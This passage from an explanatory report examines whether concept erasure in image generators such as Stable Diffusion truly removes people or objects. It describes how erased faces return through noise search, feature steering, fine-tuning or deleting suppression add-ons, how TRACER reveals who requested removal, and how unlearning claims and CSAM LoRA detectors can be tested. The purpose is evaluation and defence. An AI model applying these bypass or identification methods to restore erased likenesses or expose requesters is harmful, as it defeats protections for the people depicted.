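After unlearning, a model may fail to draw a person because it no longer connects the name to the face, even if it could still draw the face. Many methods edit only the text pathway. According to Deng and colleagues, the cross-attention weights that these methods typically change make up 2.2% of the denoising network in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.3% in SDXL.

Xiang and colleagues tested whether edited models retained visual information about an erased person. They took a picture of the person and searched for starting noise from which the edited model, given an empty prompt, would generate that picture again. On models edited with STEREO, where every text search had failed, this succeeded in 94% of cases for Swift, 64% for Lambert and 46% for Musk. For the four objects, average success across eight erasure methods ranged from 75% to 90%.

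These numbers alone don't prove that the models kept the faces, because the test supplies a lot of information. The starting noise contains as many numbers as the compressed picture, so the search could store the picture in the noise. Xiang and colleagues confirmed this when an earlier version of their test recovered Swift in 88% of cases from a network with random weights, which had never learned anything. They then restricted the search to noise that behaves as it should in a diffusion model, and success on the random network fell to zero.

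The random network is a useful but weak control because it can't draw any faces. An erased model can still draw faces in general, and might reconstruct a stranger's face equally well from the right noise. A better control would be a trained model that never learned from pictures of the person. Without that comparison, the results show that the erased model can still produce the person's face from the right noise, but not how much this depends on what it retained about that person.

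Deng and colleagues also used an audit from earlier research, which gives the edited network a partly noised picture of the concept and measures how well the network restores it. For the ten SDXL objects, six earlier methods had confidence scores between 0.62 and 0.85, where lower is better, and AVCE scored 0.18. AVCE edits the self-attention layers as well, which process the picture without direct text input, so it may remove more of the visual knowledge. But it uses the audit's signal during erasure, so a good score on the same audit is weaker evidence than a good score on a test its designers hadn't used. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions rest on one auditing protocol and three kinds of prompt search.

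*VisualErase* (2026) likewise argues that defences against searched prompts still concentrate on text, and proposes specifying what the model should draw after erasure.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, used sparse autoencoders to find internal features that responded to a concept in the original model but had weakened after erasure. They then strengthened those features in the edited model while it generated pictures of new scenes, and compared the results with those from strengthening random features. They counted a concept as recovered if it appeared significantly more often than with random features, by at least 20 percentage points.

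The experiment covered 13 concepts and six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For everyday objects, 21 of the 23 combinations of concept and method that the researchers could test met the standard, as did all five for sexual content. Only 14 of 39 met it for artistic styles and copyrighted characters or logos. None of the concepts was a real person.

The high rate for objects partly reflects how the researchers selected the results. They ran each combination in two configurations and counted the better one, and test results influenced some of their choices. When they fixed the settings in advance and tried to generate new pictures of cats from a model edited with UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures (15%), compared with 0 of 48 for random features. The rate for the same combination in the main experiment was 76%. In a test on a newer model, FLUX.1, with a dog breed erased,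 the corresponding counts were 11 of 48 and 8 of 48, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This result is also hard to interpret, for a reason similar to the one with starting noise. The strengthened signal comes from the original model and could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. Shi and colleagues therefore say only that the edited model still responds to this signal, and leave open how much information about the concept remains.

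### Further training

People often fine-tune models they have downloaded, usually for reasons unrelated to what the developer erased. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a different problem, summarises earlier research as showing that erased concepts often return after such harmless fine-tuning or when users change how the model generates pictures, but it gives no rates. A plausible explanation is that erasure makes fairly small changes to weights the model also uses for other things, and nothing in the later training preserves those changes. Some newer methods, including Meta-Unlearning, try to make erasure last through further training.

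What such a result shows depends on the pictures used for further training. If a model can generate an erased person again after fine-tuning on landscapes, it must have retained something about them, because the landscapes contained nothing to learn it from. Shi and colleagues also mention tests that restore a concept by fine-tuning on a few pictures of it. These are much weaker evidence of retention, since fine-tuning can also teach a model things it never knew, as in the Pokémon experiment by Creţu and colleagues. To show that the model had retained the person, researchers would have to find that it learns them faster or from fewer pictures than a comparable model that was never trained on them.

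### What else the edit changes

Erasing one person can change how the model draws others. The smallest change to $W$ that replaces the output for a name $e$, if the embedding has length 1, is

$$W = W_0 + (v - W_0e)\,e^\top$$

For another name $r$, the edit changes the output by $(v - W_0e)$ times the overlap $e^\top r$. If two celebrities' embeddings overlap by 0.8, erasing the first changes the second's output by 80% as much as the first's. UCE's list of words to keep is meant to prevent this, but no developer can list everyone who resembles an erased person.

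Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, found that existing methods can preserve everyday scenes but struggle to preserve concepts closely related to the erased one, such as Will Smith when Barack Obama is erased. They tested this with 50 celebrities whose names were not given to the erasure methods. Their own method limits how far the erased name can move from its original meaning and keeps it close to a general word such as "person". It balanced erasing some celebrities with preserving others better than the methods they compared it with. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) attributes such damage to structure shared by the erased and preserved concepts, and tries to keep the edit from affecting that structure.

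The damage can also spread to things that often appear in the same pictures. Kim and colleagues found that models stopped generating fresh water after tench, a freshwater fish, was erased, and stopped generating stars after Van Gogh's style was erased. After sexual content was erased, some models had trouble generating people at all. Standard quality scores can miss this because they average over thousands of unrelated prompts. Kim and colleagues therefore prompt the edited model for the associated concept and check whether CLIP ranks that concept above 80 unrelated words for the resulting image. These scores had a correlation of 0.905 with counts by human raters.

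Erasure can also compromise the privacy of the people who asked for removal. In the equation above, the difference between the edited and original weights contains the erased name's embedding $e$. Someone who has both versions of a model can therefore check which words from a list explain the difference. TRACER, a test by Deng and colleagues, does this in seconds without generating images. With 12 erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it identified exactly which objects had been erased in 94–100% of the models for each method and number of objects.

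Comparing images from the two models was far less effective. When ESD had erased five objects, this method found only 16% of them, even though the researchers supplied the number of erased objects.

These tests covered objects and artistic styles, but Deng and colleagues point out that a developer might erase a small group of people for privacy reasons, and the edited weights could then reveal who they were. TRACER can find only names on its list, which offers some protection to people who aren't famous, but someone who already suspects that a particular person asked for removal can add that name.

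### Is blocking enough?

A developer can reply that an edit should be judged by whether it reliably stops users from getting a picture of someone by typing their name, not by whether it deletes the face from the model, because most harm to people comes from that use. Such an edit would protect people even if a laboratory test could still find traces of the face.

This argument is a good one when applied to a hosted service, where users have only black-box access. In the celebrity tests, black-box searches rarely succeeded against ESD and never against STEREO. The company running the service can also combine erasure with filters, watch for repeated attempts and update the model when someone finds a weakness. It can also leave the weights unchanged and suppress the concept during generation, but this is slower. Xiahou and colleagues found that three such methods increased generation time by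 14–126%.

But blocking a person's name doesn't stop users from supplying that person's face in a photograph, if the service accepts uploads. It also doesn't fulfill a request that the company stop using the person's data or remove its influence on the model.

The argument is much weaker for downloadable weights. Users can delete any add-on that suppresses the concept, which is why Chatthee and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison. Users can also search with full access to the weights, which nearly always brought the celebrities back after ESD. Or they can fine-tune the model on photographs of the person. Xiahou and colleagues assume that a provider who publishes weights isn't responsible for what others do by modifying them. That may be a reasonable way to define a research problem, but it doesn't protect the people depicted from those modifications.

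Even when a model's weights can be downloaded, an unlearning edit can prevent accidental likenesses and stop users who don't know how to get around it. The edit is more effective if the developer makes it before the first release, because nobody outside the company then has the original weights, which both TRACER and the test by Shi and colleagues require. If the original model is already public, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 is, anyone who wants images of the erased person can use the old version.

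## How an unlearning claim should be tested

A developer who says that a model has unlearned someone may mean that it no longer generates images of them, that it no longer copies certain photographs, or that it behaves as if it had never been trained on images of them. Testers first have to establish which the developer means, then look for evidence that would disprove the claim.

### Stating the claim

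An unlearning claim should cover either a list of images or a person. A list of images must include resized and recompressed copies, since the model may have learned the same photograph from another file. A claim about a person also covers new likenesses of them, so testers need photographs of that person and a face-recognition threshold.

There is less research on claims about images, and most of it concerns models that take no text prompt, as Shi and colleagues note in *ReTrack*.

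The developer also has to identify the model. A cryptographic hash identifies the exact version of the weights, but the text encoder and any filters also affect the output. If a filter on the company's server blocks images of a person, the claim is true of the service, but the model may still be able to generate them.

Finally, the developer should state what access the claim assumes, such as ordinary use of a website, repeated searches or a copy of the weights. The developer should publish all this, along with the pass thresholds, before testing begins. Otherwise it can choose thresholds that the finished model happens to meet.

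### Choosing the comparison

The best comparison for an unlearned model is a reference model that the developer retrains from scratch on the same data without the disputed pictures. Cho, Hwang and colleagues call this the gold standard in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025).

The edited model should be compared with a reference model trained without the person's images, as well as with the original. Suppose the original produces a recognisable face from someone's name in 60% of attempts, and the edited model does so in 2%. If the reference also does so in 2%, through chance resemblance, the edit has removed everything this test can detect. If the reference does so in only 0.1%, the edited model has probably retained something about the person.

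Cho and colleagues show that an unlearning test can mislead if it doesn't compare the edited model with one that never trained on the material to be forgotten. They prompted models for pictures in the style of Van Gogh. Models that had never trained on his style drew in a consistent style of their own, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds, across different training runs. Models edited with two erasure methods scored 98% and 100% on the usual test, in which a classifier checks that the pictures no longer look like Van Gogh's. But the edited models' pictures were inconsistent or had no particular style, unlike those from the models that had never trained on his style.

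To measure this difference, Cho and colleagues propose a score called FADE. For a prompt $c$, let $p_r(x \mid c)$ be the probability that the reference generates picture $x$, and $p_u(x \mid c)$ the probability that the edited model does. Then

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}\left[\log\frac{p_r(x\mid c)}{p_u(x\mid c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_u}\left[\log\frac{p_u(x\mid c)}{p_r(x\mid c)}\right]$$

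Identical models score 0. If a prompt had only two possible outputs, and the reference model produced them 90% and 10% of the time while the edited model produced each 50% of the time, the score would be 0.88. Diffusion models don't output these probabilities, so the researchers estimate the score from the two models' denoising errors. In their experiments on language and image models, many unlearning methods left the model further from the reference than it was before the edit.

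This is strong evidence against the claim that those models behave as if they had never trained on the data. It matters less to someone who only wants a model to stop generating images of them. The score can also miss rare copies. With 100 outputs per prompt, the number Cho and colleagues use for language models, a photograph that appears in one output in 1,000 would be absent from the sample about 90% of the time.

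The reference model must be trained without the pictures that the unlearning claim covers. If the claim is about one portrait of Barack Obama, the reference omits only that portrait. It can still draw him, and so can an edited model that matches it, which is the right result for that claim. If the claim is about Obama himself, the reference must omit every picture of him, including those not labeled with his name, and its text encoder must not have learned the name elsewhere.

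One reference is rarely enough, because training is random and two references will also differ from each other. Suppose the developer trains $k$ of them and compares every model's average error on the disputed photographs. If the unlearning were exact, the edited model would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it would have the lowest error with probability

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

With three references, that is 25%. Reducing it to 5% takes 19 references, which would cost $11.4 million if each training run cost $600,000, as Dubiński and colleagues estimated for Stable Diffusion. A very large gap could be convincing with fewer references, but only if the testers know roughly how much results normally vary between training runs.

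A developer that has trained a full-size reference could release it instead of editing the original model. Full-size references therefore make most sense as a one-off check of an unlearning method that the developer will use for many later requests.

Testing an unlearning method on small models takes less computing power. The developer trains some models with planted pictures, such as photographs of consenting volunteers, and some without, then applies the method to the first group and compares the result with the second. This shows whether the method can work, but a larger model may store pictures differently. The planted pictures should appear in the training data about as often as the disputed ones did. Fine-tuning a large model on a few planted pictures takes even less computing power, but it exaggerates memorisation.

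*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether data still influences a model after unlearning, without needing a retrained model for comparison. Before relying on the test for image generators, testers would have to check its results against some models that were actually retrained without the data.

### Which test can refute which claim

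Deng and colleagues distinguish three levels of evaluation: the pictures a model generates, searches for inputs that bring a concept back, and the model's internal representations. Other researchers measure how quickly a model relearns the removed data, or run membership tests on it. Each test can refute a different claim:

| Test | Claim that a failure refutes | What a pass leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
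| Ordinary prompts with fresh starting noise | Users can't get the person by asking | Unusual wording |
| Searches for prompts or embeddings | Determined users can't get the person | Better searches |
| Internal features | The model retains no visual information about the person | Information that the audit doesn't measure |
| Further training on unrelated pictures | The removal lasts through fine-tuning | Other training data and settings |
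| Membership inference | The model behaves as if it had never trained on the photographs | Almost everything, if the test is weak |

Testers should also run every test on the reference model, because a long search or fine-tuning on pictures of the person can itself supply the face. If a search works equally well on both models, it provides no evidence that the edited model retained anything. It still shows that someone with the weights can get the picture, so it can refute a claim that the edit blocks the picture, but not a claim that the edited model no longer retains the face.

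For membership tests, testers can subtract the reference model's error on each picture from the edited model's error, as Joseph and Hoshen did with original and fine-tuned models. This removes most of the variation that arises because some pictures are harder than others. In one of their experiments, the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.989.

An edited model can fail this test in either direction. A lower error than the reference's suggests that the model retained something, while a higher one suggests that the edit went too far. NegGrad, a simple method that Shi and colleagues describe, pushes the model's noise predictions away from the correct ones on the removed photographs. The model's errors on those photographs could then be higher than on pictures it never saw, and an outsider might be able to use that difference to work out which photographs the developer removed.

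### How many pictures to generate

The calculation for sampling a filtered dataset also works for generated pictures. If testers generate 3,000 pictures from prompts with a person's name and none shows the person, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is at most about 0.1%. But if a service receives ten million such requests, a failure rate of 0.1% would produce about 10,000 pictures of the person. To lower the limit to one expected failure in ten million requests, testers would need to generate about 30 million pictures without a failure.

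The calculation assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of what users type. Generating 100 pictures from each of 30 prompts also gives 3,000 pictures, but it is a much weaker test than using 3,000 different prompts. If 2% of prompts always reproduce the person, a random sample of 30 will include none of them 55% of the time. Testers also need to run the most dangerous prompts, such as the bare name, many times with fresh starting noise, because Komaei Koma and colleagues found that a prompt can pass once and fail later.

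If the face-recognition system misses some likenesses, the upper limit on how often the model produces them rises. For example, if the system finds only 80% of real likenesses, 3,000 images with none detected put the limit at about 0.125%. Results from ordinary prompts don't limit what a deliberate search could find, so the developer should report searches separately, with the number of attempts and the computation used.

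### Side effects and outside testers

An edit that ruins the model will pass most of these tests, so the developer should also report overall picture quality and results for people with similar names or faces and for things that often appear in the same pictures. If the edited model has lost an ability that the reference also lacks, the missing data explains the loss. Otherwise, the edit caused it.

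Outsiders should run the final test, because a developer who knows the tests can keep adjusting the model until it passes. They should keep some prompts and search methods secret until the developer has finalized the model. They need the original and edited weights, the references and, with the person's permission, the photographs. The work has to be confidential, since comparing the two sets of weights can reveal who asked for removal.

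### An invented case

Nora, an imaginary dentist, is not a public figure. A company trained an image generator on 20 photographs of her. Five are copies of a portrait from her clinic's website, captioned with her name. The other 15 are all different pictures from a running club's page, and they don't name her. The company offers the model on its website and as a download.

Nora asks for removal, and the company edits the model. Because hers is the first such request, it also trains three full-size references without the 20 photographs to check its method. These are the invented results:

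| Test | Original | Edited | References |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near copies in 3,000 prompts with her name | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Likenesses in the same 3,000 pictures | 210 | 3 | 2–5 |
| Likenesses from 500 black-box searches | 160 | 1 | 0–2 |
| Photographs recovered by white-box search, out of 16 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Likenesses in 3,000 prompts after training on landscapes | 205 | 60 | 2–4 |
| Average error on her photographs, compared with the references' mean | 4% lower | 2% lower | Within 1% |

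Based on the first row, the company can claim that prompts with Nora's name copy one of the photographs in at most about 0.1% of attempts. It can't claim the same about the running pictures, because the model never learned to associate them with her name. Testing those would require prompts based on their own captions.

Three likenesses in 3,000 pictures put the upper limit on the rate at about 0.26%. The reference models, which never had her pictures, produced about as many, so the company can also say that typing her name yields her likeness about as rarely as it does in those models. The black-box searches extend this finding to more persistent users of the website, but only for the search methods tested.

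The white-box search recovered four photographs from the edited model and none from the references, so the company can't say that it removed those photographs from the downloadable version. It also can't say that the removal is lasting, because training on landscapes, which contained nothing about Nora, brought her likeness back in 2% of pictures.

The membership result adds little. The edited model has a lower error than all three references, but that would happen 25% of the time even if the unlearning were exact. If this had been the only difference, the company could have claimed that its tests found no clear evidence of remaining influence, but not that they proved there was none.

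So the company can truthfully tell Nora that its website no longer draws her on request more often than would happen by chance, but not that the model has forgotten her. Since the company already has three models that never trained on her pictures, it could do what she asked by releasing one of them.

### When the test pictures would be illegal

Nora's testers can generate as many portraits as they like, but generating child sexual abuse material is illegal for any purpose, including testing, in the US and many other countries, according to MIT's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*.

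*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that produces no images. The researchers, from MIT, Boston University and the child-safety non-profit Thorn, wanted to help platforms that host LoRA add-ons detect those trained on abuse material.

Their method, Gaussian probing, feeds random noise to the model with the add-on attached and runs the denoising steps without a prompt. It records the activity $H$ in some of the network's inner layers but never decodes a picture. It then averages over $T$ steps and $m$ draws of noise:

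$$\Phi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H^{(t)}_j$$

A simple classifier learns from labelled examples which values of $\Phi$ indicate harmful training. On two of the three base models in preliminary experiments with legal adult material, the method separated adult from harmless add-ons well but barely distinguished two harmless datasets. This suggests that it detects content rather than incidental features of a dataset.

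For the main test, the researchers had access to abuse add-ons through authorised organisations and did not handle the underlying images. The classifier caught every one. The last column shows the highest miss rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence, if the add-ons were a random sample:

| Base model | Abuse add-ons | Missed | Upper limit on miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | 15% |
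| SDXL | 34 | 0 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | 4% |

Suriyakumar and colleagues caution against reading the result as near-perfect detection in practice. The classifier wrongly flagged under 1% of harmless add-ons for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.2% for FLUX. At the 4.2% rate, a platform with 100,000 harmless FLUX add-ons would get about 4,200 false alarms. Some of the adult add-ons it flagged may actually have been trained on abuse material.

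The test shows whether someone trained an add-on directly on such material. It doesn't cover harmful combinations of add-ons or show whether a base model has unlearned anything. Adapting it to test unlearning would be difficult, because the classifier would need many examples of base models with and without the harmful ability. The classifier might also learn to recognise the edit and pass any edited model, even if the ability remained.

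Testing on harmless stand-ins avoids the legal problem, but the results may not carry over to the real target. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) uses the age of the people in the training pictures as a stand-in and examines only the add-on's weights, without running the model. For unlearning, a developer could remove a harmless combination of concepts, such as the child wearing glasses in the filtering experiment by Creţu and colleagues, and run the whole protocol on it. If the method fails on several stand-ins, nobody should trust it on abuse material. Success is weaker evidence, because the real material may have appeared more or less often in training or been captioned differently.

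### Legal permission to test

Section 111 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain criminal offences. The defence would apply when they directly test whether a technology can create prohibited material, or investigate whether someone made it for that purpose. The regulations can impose conditions and fees, and can make it an offence to break the conditions.

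The government's reason, which applies directly to unlearning, was that developers otherwise can't "verify the effectiveness of any interventions", according to a memorandum published by UK Parliament. Authorised testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the government announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The listed offences also include creating fake intimate images of adults, so the defence could cover tests for sexual deepfakes.

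The power protects testers only once the government makes regulations under it. Parliament has to approve these regulations, as the minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), and the government does not appear to have made any yet. Until it does, a UK tester who generates an abuse image risks prosecution under existing law.

The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator adapted for abuse material. The maximum sentence is five years, but the offence was not yet in force in August 2026. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet says the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse, not at AI developers, and that the testing power could let relevant organisations possess such models to study them.

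Even authorised testers should start with stand-ins and internal tests, so that they create as few new abuse images as possible.
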